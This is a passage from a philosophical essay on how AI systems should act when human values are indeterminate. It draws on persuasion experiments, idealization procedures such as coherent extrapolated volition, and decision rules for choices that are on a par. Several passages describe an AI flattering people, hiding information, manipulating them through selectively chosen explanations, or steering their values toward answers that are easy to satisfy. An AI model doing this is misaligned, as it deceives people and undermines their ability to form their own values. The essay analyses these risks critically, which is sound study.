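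In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional from a fundraising firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the professionals raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision.

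*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 53 people rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a harsher view of acts they had rated below the middle of a nine-point scale and a more lenient view of acts they had rated above it. Among the 26 people with relevant ratings who returned for the follow-up, the average for the acts they had judged mildly rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. The average for the acts people had judged severely fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings barely changed for scenarios where the chatbot discussed something else.

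The experiment pressed participants only toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to become less extreme anyway when people rate the same thing again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the comparison scenarios are a poor check on it because their ratings started near the middle, at about 5.4. The sample was also small, young and recruited at one university.

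None of these experiments asked about an option that nobody had considered before, where an AI might have more influence or less. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, about 7.0 points compared with 5.4 among the better informed, and everyone will know little about merged minds. The effect may also have faded partly because people went back to opinions that their friends, newspapers and habits support. On a new question they would have no such opinion to go back to, so the influence might last longer, although nobody has tested this. On the other hand, the AI seems to have persuaded people largely through factual claims, and there are fewer familiar facts about a merged mind than about the National Health Service. People may also be warier of a proposal to transform humanity than of a policy change.

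The researchers had also instructed these AIs to persuade, so the results show what current systems can do when asked but give little evidence about whether a system would steer people unprompted. A change of opinion also isn't bad in itself. If an AI tells people true things they didn't know, their new answers may be closer to their idealized values than their old ones. Still, the experiments make it implausible that people's answers are too rigid for an AI to affect, and on an open question even a modest push could determine which answer people adopt.

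### Hasn't history always done this?

The most natural reply is that culture, politics and chance have always settled open questions for humans, whose values have never been complete enough to settle them. For example, Lincoln decided that he could use force against secession, and Americans today judge secession partly by values that his decision helped to create. If that is acceptable, it is not obvious why an AI's influence would be worse.

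Still, other people could contest Lincoln's decision. Congress approved his early war measures after the fact, the Supreme Court upheld his naval blockade by a single vote, and voters could have removed him in 1864. But these checks were far from perfect, since people in the seceding states took no part in that election and a war that killed more than 600,000 people settled the question. History therefore doesn't offer a clear standard that an AI would fail, though an AI's influence could be no worse than a civil war and still be very bad.

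Speed is one way an AI might differ. In the persuasion experiments, speed separated the machine from the best humans, since a person can't check 37 claims in the time it takes to read them. But Armstrong notes that a politician can already change the opinions of a large part of the public with a single announcement. A fast change does little harm if people have time to reconsider it, so speed matters mainly when it prevents a dissenting view from forming before the decision takes effect.

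A larger difference is that many people might consult the same system. In the earlier table, future B scores 1000 on one completion and 0 on the other, and future C does the reverse. If a thousand separate communities each fall into B or C by accident, about half will get each, and if scores add up across communities, the total is about 500,000 on both completions. If one AI persuades them all to choose B, the total is a million on one completion and 0 on the other. Separate communities can also look at one another and change course. Hackenburg and colleagues note that whoever builds the most persuasive systems could tilt public contests by choosing which positions those systems argue for, even if everyone had equal access to them. Competing AIs would reduce this danger if they had different views, but might not if they learned from much the same data.

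Like the child in the career example, an AI may also have a motive to steer us toward the answers that are easiest to satisfy, whereas accidents don't favor those answers. Chatbots are commonly trained by having people compare finished responses and rewarding the ones they prefer. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may encourage a system to win approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Advertisers, politicians and preachers have also sought approval, and have sometimes changed what people value to get it. An AI would differ from them in degree, depending on how well it can predict which changes in us will win approval.

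The values that are easiest to satisfy may ask for almost nothing, like those of a person who has learned to be content in front of a blank wall. A defender of low stakes might still welcome an AI with this motive, since if no answer is correct, giving us easily satisfied values seems to do us a favor. But most people would object to becoming such a person, and to an AI arranging it, so their own judgments rule this out.

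Irreversibility seems worse than any of these because it takes away the remedy for the others. People who can still change their minds can correct an answer that came too fast, from a single source or from a flatterer. Some historical changes were irreversible, such as the loss of languages and religions whose last followers died, but no ruler has been able to stop every later generation from reconsidering. An AI that kept restoring people's first opinions, as Bob's does, might manage it without persuading anyone of anything new.

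### When is influence on values legitimate?

People often want their values to change. Someone who takes up classical music or becomes a parent may hope to care about things that mean little to them now, and tutors and therapists exist partly to help with this. Carroll and colleagues define influence broadly enough to include all of these cases. An AI that avoided all influence would have to withhold this help, so an objection to AI influence has to explain why some cases are wrong and others are not.

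One account of legitimate value change starts from freedom. In one sense, people are free when nobody holds arbitrary power over them. In another, defended by the philosopher Charles Taylor, they are free to the extent that they have effectively determined themselves and the shape of their lives. On this account, an influence is objectionable if it weakens people's ability to determine their own values. John Stuart Mill's defense of liberty adds that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

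This account doesn't require the original values to have been correct, or even determinate, so it still applies to questions that human values don't settle. Suppose two people end up with the same view of merged minds, one after reading the arguments on both sides and the other because an assistant showed her only the arguments that would make her easier to please. Perhaps neither view is mistaken, but the assistant has interfered with the second person's ability to work out her own view. One useful test is whether the influence would still work if she knew exactly how it worked. Good teaching usually passes this test, while selective presentation usually fails. The persuaders in the policy experiments would do badly on it when they relied on false claims, because participants could not tell which claims were false.

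An AI can also do wrong by preventing a change. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value collapse" for the way simple, explicit measures can replace the richer values they stand for. A student who came to university out of curiosity starts to pay attention only to grades, and so stops noticing what might have reminded her why she came. An AI that sorts job applicants by a firm's stated criteria can do the same to the firm. A human recruiter sometimes meets an unusual candidate and realizes that the criteria left something out, whereas an efficient filter removes that candidate before anybody sees the application. Explicit measures do help people compare things across different settings, but an AI that pursues today's explicit values everywhere could settle open questions by ensuring that nobody encounters them.

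On this account, Lincoln's choice was partly legitimate, because he argued for it in public and rivals could oppose him. An AI could meet the same conditions by explaining that a question is open, presenting several answers, saying which would suit its own goals, and giving people time to disagree. Carlsmith suggests that AIs that are unsure how to handle a philosophical issue might often be able to just ask us. But the way an AI asks may affect the answer, as it did with the foreign reporters, so even a sincere AI has to choose how to ask.

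Somebody also has to judge which ways of asking are acceptable. Lying to people is clearly manipulation, but suppose a superintelligence can predict how each of a thousand honest explanations would affect you, and it has to give you one of them. If it picks the one that leads to the answer it prefers, most people would call that manipulation. The case is harder if it picks the one you would find clearest, and this also happens to lead to the answer it prefers. Human practice developed among speakers who couldn't make such predictions, so it may not settle whether this is manipulation. Carlsmith regards manipulation as a more urgent problem than, say, how to settle space, because people will probably rely on AIs that can manipulate them while they are still researching how to make AIs trustworthy. Those AIs would have to extend our concept of manipulation to cases we can't understand, in ways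 we would endorse.

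## Why the choice of idealization procedure matters

When people say that an AI should extend our concepts in ways we would endorse, they are appealing to idealized values. Many of them accept that human values are incomplete today and expect reflection to complete them. We have no verdict on merged minds now, but we might have one if we knew more about them and thought longer, and perhaps an AI should act on that verdict. If so, far fewer questions are indeterminate than it seems, and an AI makes a mistake if its answer differs from the one we would reach on reflection.

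Carlsmith calls the philosophical form of this idea *idealizing subjectivism*, the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after an idealization procedure. The "because" distinguishes this view from moral realism. For a moral realist, a better-informed person notices value that was there anyway, whereas for an idealizing subjectivist, her improved attitudes make the thing valuable for her, so there is no further fact about its value for her to get right.

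### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed the best-known idealization procedure for AI in 2004, calling it *coherent extrapolated volition*. A superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act on these wishes where they agree and hold back where they conflict. Yudkowsky recognized that the extrapolation might produce many different possible results, which he called "spread". He meant the procedure as a starting point, which the extrapolated people could replace with a better one.

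An advantage of the proposal is that nobody has to write a list of values, which might leave out something like boredom. It also allows for people being wrong about what they want. Someone devoted to his new puppy will stop caring about its happiness if he learns it is a mindless robot. Someone else prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays to swap vacation tickets in a circle until she notices what she is doing.

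In Carlsmith's puppy example, the person is wrong about a fact, and learning the truth corrects his mistake. The person in the vacation example could learn everything about the three cities and still have to decide which preference to drop. Carlsmith suspects that idealization gets much of its appeal from cases like the puppy, although its defenders need it to work in cases like the vacation.

If a paperclip maximizer's program has a place where its goal is written, engineers can make it smarter and better informed and then check that the goal is still the same. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such place. They have a tangle of desires, habits and principles, which an idealization procedure has to turn into a ranking. We can't check the procedure by asking whether it preserved a person's values, because on the idealizing view her values are whatever the procedure produces. Yet some procedures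 are obviously bad, such as brain surgery that makes her want to fill the universe with helium. A defender of idealization therefore has to explain which procedures are good.

### What a procedure has to specify

An idealization procedure has to specify what information the person gets. The usual answer is all of it, but a being that could hold all the facts might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith asks what an ant would want if it had full information, and doubts that the answer would tell us much about the ant. Some information may also change people in ways they now dread. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. If the procedure requires an altruist to read it, she will become an egoist and be glad she read it.

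The order in which someone receives information may matter too. Carlsmith describes a man who meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Reading every other book later would not necessarily undo this, because Seneca would already have influenced how he read them. In the survey about foreign reporters, the order of two questions changed many people's answers, and an idealization procedure might involve millions of questions.

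The designers also have to decide how to change the person's mind. More memory and faster thinking look fairly neutral, but more empathy doesn't, since somebody has to judge that empathy is an improvement. Removing biases may not be neutral either. In arithmetic, a bias is a tendency to miss the right answer, but if value has no right answer apart from the procedure, it is hard to say what makes an attitude a bias rather than one of the person's values. Removing desires that people wish they didn't have raises a similar problem. A woman who wants her colleague to fail, and wishes she didn't want this, has two conflicting desires, and it isn't obvious why the second should win just because it is about the first.

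Surroundings can also shape what people come to value. Lukas Gloor, who writes about moral anti-realism, points out that someone who reflects in a safe place, where nothing is urgent, may come to see herself as a guardian of a future utopia, while someone surrounded by present injustices may decide that her task is to fight them.

It is also unclear when idealization should stop. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years and take only steps that another ten copies would endorse after a thousand years of their own. He then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checking, and compares this to a game of naming the largest number. In practice, a committee can stop when its budget runs out. But if the procedure defines what is valuable, then what is valuable would depend on the size of the budget, which is strange.

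Finally, somebody has to choose whose reflection counts. Yudkowsky chooses humanity, but that leaves open whether to include people not yet born, and whether the participants should vote, bargain or argue until they agree. The same issue can come up for one person, because copies of her that reflect separately may disagree.

### Does a subjectivist have a reason to idealize?

In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch argued that subjectivists, who ground value in desire, have no good reason to idealize desires. He compares desires to a watch. Replacing a flat battery makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on your watch. If your watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm. Subjectivists think desires determine value in this way, so they seem to have no reason to improve them. Enoch suspects that they idealize because actual desires give implausible answers,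 and that this makes the theory ad hoc.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that improved desires can track the facts about what each option would be like. To find out which ice cream you like best, testers might have you cleanse your palate between flavors, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first one. They do this so that you respond to the ice cream itself, and they don't need to believe that there is a correct favorite apart from what you like. A desire based on a false picture of an option is in a sense not a desire for that option. If a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but would be unhappy in the marriage, the marriage she wants isn't available.

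Enoch also thinks that only actual desires can connect a person to her own good without alienating her from it. Sobel replies that visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and that it would be odd to refuse their advice because it might lead to new desires. Enoch concedes that his objection does not apply to subjectivists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, as many do.

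Sobel's argument seems the stronger one, but it justifies much less than coherent extrapolated volition requires. It supports giving people an accurate picture of their options, but not making them more empathetic, and it doesn't settle which of her three preferences the traveler should drop. In some cases even an accurate picture may be impossible to get. Sobel recalls his own earlier objection that nobody can experience all of her possible first kisses, because after one of them she is no longer a person who has never kissed anyone. Varying the order of the flavors works because a palate can recover between them, but nobody knows how to reverse the effects of a year spent as part of a merged mind so that someone could judge the next option afresh.

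### Ideal selves that disagree

Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself who has gone through a procedure that gave him full information. The idealized self shows him his ideal world, where intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. They are computing something that the ordinary Carlsmith has no concept for, and the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the idealized self warns him that this would be an enormous mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the procedure. But effective brainwashing would also make him agree, so the fact that he would agree doesn't tell him whether his idealized self has discovered something precious or lost his way. He suspects there may be no answer.

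A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his own idealized self might turn out like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self. He sees what you would value under some conditions as one more fact about you, which has authority over you only if you grant it.

You may also have many idealized selves. *Too many cooks* (Horne 2022) describes a woman, Greenie, who wants health, friends, enriching experiences and intellectual stimulation, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. With full information and consistent desires, she might become a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investor in green technology. She might also become an eco-terrorist who finds friendship, purpose and intellectual stimulation in planning attacks on power stations. A subjectivist, unlike an objectivist,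 can say there are reasons against killing people only if those reasons come from Greenie's own desires.

Information can narrow the choice. Someone who learns that the glass contains petrol rather than gin no longer wants to drink it. But information also reveals options people would love and have never considered, and Horne expects this to leave a bewildering number of good lives. A single idealized Greenie might appreciate all these lives and find them equally attractive, in which case she can't advise the actual Greenie which to choose. Or there might be a different idealized Greenie for each life, and the conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist, who would despise her.

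One could break the tie by following the idealized self most like the actual person, but likeness could mean keeping the largest number of her present desires, the strongest ones, or the ones she has had longest. Horne also asks why likeness should count at all, since the reason for idealizing was that the actual self is often mistaken.

The idealized selves could vote instead. In a Borda count, for example, each self ranks the options, and higher-ranked options get more points. Horne thinks a rule like this might favor the moderate careers, and he is fairly confident that some voting rule would produce a winner. His main objection is that Greenie would have little reason to care about the result. She couldn't follow the election, and the selves who supported the winning option might have had incompatible reasons.

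The AI researcher Richard Ngo reaches a similar position by considering where moral intuitions come from. Evolution gave people responses to familiar situations, and these responses conflict when people apply them on a much larger scale. For example, most people think that killing a child is terrible and that not having one is fine, but many also think extinction would be terrible even if it happened only because nobody had children. Ngo doubts that any simple and precise theory can respect all such judgments.

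Ngo objects to relying on an idealized self to resolve the conflict, because no version of a person is the canonical idealized one and different ways of idealizing could lead to very different ethical beliefs. He adds that even if there were a canonical version, consulting it would only defer the question, since it might read his argument, agree with it, and conclude that ethics has no complete answer. A defender of coherent extrapolated volition could accept that conclusion but would still lack the missing verdicts. Ngo would rather leave ethics incomplete forever than complete it by raising future generations without the intuitions that stand in the way.

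### Two procedures and one verdict to find

Suppose Ana has no view on whether it would be good for five friends to merge into one mind. Two teams offer to help her find out what she would think on reflection.

The first team has her read every relevant argument and debate critics for a century, then spend a year as part of a merged mind before separating again. The second team puts the year of merging before the century of reading and debate. Both teams give her the same information and the same amount of time.

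After the first procedure, Ana opposes merging. A century of reading convinced her that friendship matters because friends are separate people who choose each other, and when she then merged, she found nobody left to choose. After the second procedure, she favors it. She read the same arguments while remembering a closeness that few of their authors had known, and it seemed to her that they were writing about something they didn't understand.

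The teams can't both be right if there is one right answer, so they ask the idealized Anas which procedure was better. Each endorses the procedure that produced her. The first Ana says the second was given an addictive experience before she had the means to judge it, and the second says the first was filled with prejudices before she knew what she was talking about. Carlsmith points out that such endorsements are weak evidence, because someone who brainwashes you into wanting paperclips can easily make you approve of the brainwashing too.

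The actual Ana has no opinion about which procedure is better, so the teams propose to idealize her on that question too. Again she can read first or merge first, and the order may decide which procedure she picks. The teams could have the two idealized Anas argue before a jury, but somebody would have to choose the jurors, and a juror who had merged might side with the second Ana. Any method of choosing between procedures is itself a procedure, so the teams have to stop at one that nobody has shown to be better than its rivals.

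Some questions still have determinate answers. If both Anas think it wrong to merge people against their will, the order didn't matter for that question. Ana would also reject a third team that proposed to repeat a slogan to her until she believed it. She can judge procedures as well as options, and the regress is a problem only where neither kind of judgment gives an answer.

### Can reflection converge?

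The two Anas might agree if they carried on for another thousand years. If all reasonable procedures converged, the choice between them would affect only how long it took to reach the answer. Nobody has run anything close to this experiment, so we don't know whether they would converge.

Taking small steps can make convergence more likely. People could first deal with whatever leaves them no time to think, such as wars and the risk of extinction, and then let their somewhat wiser successors choose the next improvement. The early steps are quite convincing, since almost everyone has reason to trust herself more when she is rested than when she is exhausted. But a long series of small changes can end far from where it began, even if the people at each stage approve of the next one.

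Carlsmith describes how his trust would change along such a path. He imagines ghostly copies of himself, outside the world, who can visit any place or time, experiment on themselves under careful supervision, and build a civilization devoted to working out what matters. At first he would be strongly inclined to follow their advice. As they became harder to understand, he would lose confidence, and at some point he would be deciding whether they had gone wrong rather than trying to find out.

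### Letting people as they are decide

Horne's own solution also leaves the final choice to the actual person. On this view, you should do what your idealized self would want you to do, where that self is the one you would choose to become if you knew about all your possible idealized selves. The chosen self then acts like a trustee, who looks after your interests using their own judgment and doesn't have to follow your present instructions. Horne thinks people already do something like this when they turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the sort of person who succeeds in it.

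One objection is that a confused and poorly informed person is a strange judge, since her confusion was the reason to idealize. Horne replies that every candidate is already coherent and fully informed, so whichever she chooses is rationally permissible. This reply is not very reassuring in Greenie's case, since one of the candidates is the eco-terrorist, and Horne imagines Greenie choosing that life with a rush of recognition. The solution also works only if there is a definite fact about whom Greenie would choose, as Horne acknowledges. If she would choose the biologist on a sunny morning and the investor on a rainy one, her values are still indeterminate.

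Carlsmith raises another problem for the view that your present preferences determine the right procedure. Suppose you favor a method of reflection and then learn that it would make you give up something you treasure. You might reasonably conclude that the method is flawed. But you can't be mistaken about the method if your preference for it defines your values.

### How much to defer to reflection

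According to Gloor, people can reasonably choose different ways of reflecting. A *conservative* strategy protects a person's existing convictions, while an *open-minded* one aims to learn as much as possible without favoring any view in advance. Most people fall between the two, and Gloor thinks the extremes are unwise for nearly everyone. Open-minded reflection makes sense for somebody who doesn't yet know what the options are, but it can't stay open-minded forever, because it has to produce an answer. Gloor doesn't think there is a correct moment to start forming convictions. Even deferring completely to a reflection procedure is a commitment, since the person has decided to trust it more than her own moral intuitions. If she already has convictions, Gloor counts giving them up as a real loss, as it was for the campaigner against animal suffering.

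Gloor's analogy is athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter are both fit, but they train differently and end up with different bodies. A marathon runner who discovers this hasn't learned that her training was a mistake. He also sees nothing wrong with reflecting in a way that may leave some of your values undefined, as long as you know this may happen.

This makes it harder to design one procedure for everyone. An open-minded procedure could erase convictions that some people would have protected, while a conservative one would commit undecided people to whatever they happened to think at the start. Letting each person choose a strategy would make the result depend on how the designers presented the choice.

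### Building values instead of discovering them

Armstrong gives up the search for one correct answer. He speaks of *synthesizing* a person's values because he doesn't think she already has a complete set for an AI to learn. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the aim of his research agenda as an "adequate utility function". The AI would do most of the inferring of preferences, but humans would have to build in the right assumptions and definitions and the method of synthesis.

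Armstrong starts from the judgments people make in ordinary life, or would make in ordinary situations that nearly happened. If someone would have wanted sushi had he walked past the restaurant, that counts as one of his preferences. Armstrong excludes judgments from extreme situations, because drugs or brain surgery could get people to endorse almost anything. He also excludes what people would want under the conditions of coherent extrapolated volition, which he considers highly untypical, unless they now wish their preferences were more like that. People's wishes about their own preferences count too, and strong enough ones can change the method of synthesis.

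Much depends on how the method combines conflicting preferences. Suppose a person wants both comfort and freedom. One future scores 10 for comfort and 1 for freedom, and another scores 5 for each. Adding the scores favors the first future, 11 to 10, while comparing the lowest scores favors the second, 5 to 1. Armstrong's method adds scores for some preferences. For others, such as preferences about what kind of person to be, it uses a smoothed version of the lowest score, so that a large gain on one can't easily make up for a disaster on another.

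He admits that some of these decisions are somewhat arbitrary. He compares them to starting a racing car's design with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and letting an AI change it later. He hopes that different starting points will lead to different but acceptable futures. The future may contain so many resources that an AI could satisfy most preferences generously without taking much from the others. One of his fears is that the scheme will become a series of patches that ends only when he can't think of any more. He also accepts that people might never endorse the resulting utility function, and that it would let their morals change only within a narrow band.

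*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees that people construct their preferences but challenges the assumption that a utility function can represent them, which also calls Armstrong's goal into question. People who are unsure whether there are moral facts raise another objection. If there are, a scheme like Armstrong's could lock in our present mistakes before anyone had discovered them. Armstrong says he would defer to a moral theory if there were compelling reasons to follow it, but he thinks it very unlikely that anyone will produce one.

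### Who picks the procedure

These critiques support the view that indeterminacy lowers the stakes. The fragility argument compares an AI's values with ours, and idealization was supposed to determine exactly what ours are when our present opinions don't settle a question. If Ana has two equally good idealized selves, an AI that forbids merging and one that encourages it each match one of them. Neither AI's values are slightly wrong, because there is no single set of idealized values for them to depart from.

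How much indeterminacy there is depends on which idealization procedures count as acceptable. Suppose a verdict is determinate only if every acceptable procedure gives it. If one procedure answers 1,000 questions and a second reverses 200 of the answers, 800 determinate verdicts remain. Adding a third can lower that number but not raise it. If we also accepted a procedure that brainwashes people into wanting paperclips, even the verdict against a universe of paperclips would no longer be determinate. So someone who argues that indeterminacy lowers the stakes can't accept every procedure without giving up the judgment that some futures are worth fearing. But excluding some requires verdicts about procedures, and people with different verdicts would exclude different ones.

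The same critiques imply that whoever sets up the procedure has a great deal of power. Somebody has to decide whether Ana reads first or merges first, and whether to add the scores for comfort and freedom or use only the lowest. An engineer might settle these seemingly technical details in an afternoon, and a superintelligence that optimized hard for the result could then devote whole galaxies to it.

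Enoch suspected philosophers of adjusting their idealization procedures to get the answers they already believed in. A developer could do this on purpose by running a dozen procedures, each accepted by thoughtful people, and building the AI around the result she liked best. Nobody could show that the result was wrong, because people really would value it after a respectable kind of reflection. An AI choosing a procedure for itself could do the same, even if it never tried to influence how anyone reflected.

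How much people stand to lose from this depends on how bad each idealized self would find the other's future. If the first Ana thinks merging is merely pointless, an AI could give half the galaxies to merged minds and half to separate ones, and both Anas might be fairly content. But if the first Ana thinks merging destroys people and the second thinks separate minds live in unbearable loneliness, each would see half of a divided universe as a horror. Whoever decided that Ana should read before she merged would then have chosen which of them gets the future she wants.

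## How to choose when no verdict exists

The two Anas disagree about merging, and no procedure settles which of them to follow. If an AI could act in a way that was safe on every admissible completion, it could leave the question open, and indeterminacy would add nothing to the danger. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several rules for acting without a verdict, but these rules can lead to very different futures.

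### Five rules applied to the five futures

The five futures scored earlier can serve as a test. The agreed improvement scores 200 on both completions, which beats familiar flourishing at 100. Future B scores 1000 on U1 and 0 on U2, and C does the reverse.

The most permissive rule lets an AI build any future that is best on at least one completion, which means B or C. The agreed improvement doesn't qualify, because it comes second on both completions.

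A more cautious rule lets the AI act only when all completions agree. If the AI may build only a future that is best on both completions, it does nothing, because no such future exists. The rule works better as a test for changes. Starting from familiar flourishing, the AI can move to the agreed improvement, which is better on both completions, but must then stop, since B would be worse on U2 and C would be worse on U1. However, the result depends on the starting point. If the world were already in B, the AI would have to leave it there, although B is worth no more than paperclips on U2.

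An AI that maximizes the worst case judges each future by the lower of its two scores. It builds the agreed improvement, whose lower score is 200, because the lower score of both B and C is 0. An AI that maximizes the average builds B or C, which both average 500. An AI could also report that B, C and the agreed improvement are all open options, and wait for people to commit to one.

Some of these rules also depend on the scale of the scores. If we multiply every U2 score by 10, or add 1000 to each, U2 still ranks the futures in the same order, but two of the rules lead to a different choice.

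| Rule | Original scores | U2 scores multiplied by 10 | 1000 added to every U2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build what is best on some completion | B or C | B or C | B or C |
| Leave familiar flourishing only if all completions agree | Agreed improvement | Agreed improvement | Agreed improvement |
| Maximize the worst case | Agreed improvement | Agreed improvement | B |
| Maximize the average | B or C | C | B or C |
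| Let people commit | People decide | People decide | People decide |

An AI that averages therefore needs to know how large a unit of U1 is compared with a unit of U2. It also needs a way to count completions. If U2 came in two nearly identical versions, C would average about 667 and B about 333, and people might have no verdict on whether two such versions count as one. An AI that maximizes the worst case needs to know which level on U1 matches which level on U2. Human verdicts might not settle any of these questions.

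Randomizing creates a problem for the cautious rules. Suppose the AI tosses a fair coin between B and C. Its expected score is 500 on each of the completions U1 and U2, which beats the agreed improvement on both. So even an AI that maximizes the worst case would toss the coin if it compared expected scores. But either result is a future that is worthless on one of the completions, so an AI that judges final outcomes would refuse the toss and keep the agreed improvement. People who want the AI to be safe probably have this second version in mind, though it gives up 300 expected points on each completion.

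Kangyu Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) proposes a mechanism for the unanimity rule. An AI would contain several scoring models that value the same things but weigh them slightly differently. It would act when they all favor the same option and treat a conflict as a sign that the choice is hard. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for price and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 9. Lisbon wins if price gets more than four sevenths of the total weight, or about 57 percent. If the models' weights for price range from 30 to 50 percent, they all pick Barcelona, and if the weights range from 50 to 65 percent, they disagree. Making Lisbon slightly cheaper wouldn't end the disagreement, just as a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice for people when neither option is better and they aren't equal.

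Wang offers this as a concept and has not built it. The designers would still have to decide which weights count as permissible. If the range is too wide, the AI will treat almost every choice as hard, and if it is too narrow, the AI will confidently choose for people who have no verdict.

### How a series of permitted choices can lose value

The permissive rule has a flaw that doesn't depend on scales. Suppose a community is living in the agreed improvement, and its AI can swap this for B. The rule allows the swap because B is better on U1. Later the AI can swap B for familiar flourishing, and the rule allows that too because familiar flourishing is better on U2. After both swaps, the community has gone from 200 to 100 on both completions, which is clearly a loss even without a verdict on B.

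Philosophers usually state the example more generally. Let A be better than A-minus, and let N be incomparable with both. An agent that treats every incomparable option as acceptable may swap A for N and then N for A-minus. In the table, B remains incomparable with any future that scores the same small positive amount on both completions. The AI could therefore swap familiar flourishing for B again, then B for a future that scores 50 on both, and continue until almost no value was left. Each swap into B is an improvement only according to U1, and each swap out of B only according to U2.

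The standard fix is to refuse any option worse than one the agent has already passed up. An AI that gave up the agreed improvement for B would then refuse familiar flourishing. It could stay in B, or return to the agreed improvement if it got the chance.

This prevents the loss, but it makes the right choice depend on the past. Suppose two AIs with the same values each look after a community in B and can move it to familiar flourishing. One gave up the agreed improvement earlier and must refuse the move, while the other started in B and may accept it. Anyone who checks only the options now available cannot tell whether either AI is following its rule, and a replacement AI without its predecessor's records could complete the loss.

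The repair can also have harsh results. Suppose the agreed improvement is gone for good, and the people in B come to think that U2 was right and that their lives are worthless. Familiar flourishing would rescue them, but their AI refuses the swap because they once had something better. An AI could avoid some of these situations by planning all its swaps in advance, but only if it could foresee which ones would become available.

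According to J. Robert G. Williams's *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), an agent whose decision depends on an indeterminate question has to resolve the question capriciously, by a random choice, and that choice then constrains the agent's later ones. Applied to the swaps, this suggests that an AI that moved to B because of U1 would have to keep following U1. It would refuse familiar flourishing and also refuse to return to the agreed improvement, although the standard repair allows that return. Two equally rational AIs could resolve the question in opposite ways and then stick to their answers. That may be fine for a person choosing between jobs, but a superintelligence that followed this theory would settle the character of the future at random and then hold everyone to the result.

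In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss objects to Williams's theory, proposes alternatives, and defends the view that no requirement of rationality essentially links what an agent does at different times. If Moss is right, an AI's earlier choice to give up the agreed improvement can't by itself make it irrational to accept familiar flourishing now. Designers who want to rule out the loss would have to give the AI a present reason to avoid it, such as caring whether people end up worse off than they could have been.

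In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams surveys three broad kinds of approach to moral decisions under indeterminacy and says we can't yet tell which will be vindicated. Someone designing an AI today therefore has no settled rule to apply.

### Leaving the commitment to people

Ruth Chang thinks an AI should never resolve a choice between options that are on a par. In a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), she argues that AI systems currently have only three good outputs when they compare two options: choose one, choose the other, or flip a coin. She would add a fourth, telling people that the choice is hard.

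Chang's example is a hiring system that ranks two candidates at the top. Arun is very productive but poor at solving problems and not much of a team player. Bing is less productive but creative and good with colleagues. The system reports that they are on a par, and the hiring committee discusses them. The committee may then *commit* to productivity on the firm's behalf, meaning that it puts itself behind this value and will treat it as more important from now on. On her view, the commitment gives Arun's productivity value that it did not have before, so Arun becomes the better candidate. The system then raises the weight of productivity just enough to put Arun ahead, and uses the new weight for later applicants.

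The committee could instead *drift*, choosing Arun for his good qualities without committing to productivity in general. The system would record the choice but still treat similar pairs as hard choices.

Chang insists that only an actual commitment counts. If the committee pretends to have committed, the system will rank a slightly more productive applicant above a rival, although the two are on a par by the committee's real values. A commitment that the system predicts perfectly but nobody makes doesn't count either. This is a serious challenge to coherent extrapolated volition. If Chang is right, an AI that correctly computes that humanity would commit to B has not made B the best future. People would have to make the commitment themselves, which they could do only if the AI waited.

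In the table, committing to what B offers would mean striking out U2. But Chang's account may not cover this case. She says that options on a par are very different in kind but roughly similar in overall value, as two good essays might be. On U2, B is worth no more than paperclips, and people could doubt that committing to such a future would make it good. The commitment would also bind later generations who took no part in it.

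Williams and Chang disagree about whether these cases are indeterminate. Chang compares them with deciding whether a blurry image shows a bus. If that is indeterminate, someone can stipulate a sharper meaning of "bus" and move on. But nobody could properly decide which foster family should take a child by stipulating a sharper meaning of "the child's best interest" or tossing a coin, so she concludes that the foster case is not indeterminate. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, accepts the basic features of such conflicts that Chang identifies. But he argues that indeterminate cases where no values conflict have the same features, so those features don't rule out indeterminacy in conflicts of value.

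What an AI should do when human values don't settle a choice might depend on which philosopher is right. On Chang's account it should hand the choice over, and on Williams's theory it should choose at random. But if people want somebody responsible to decide a matter such as a child's future, that wish is itself a verdict about how to choose, and an AI that tossed a coin could be acting wrongly on either view.

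Wang objects that earlier versions of Chang's argument don't specify what sort of AI they concern, or explain why AI systems must recognize hard choices when we never asked this of ordinary software. He also doubts that a theory of how people respond to reasons applies directly to machines that may not respond to reasons. He argues instead that AI systems must recognize hard choices because they have a wider scope than older software and work under less supervision. That seems the better argument for Chang's fourth output, since a superintelligence would have the widest scope and probably the least supervision.

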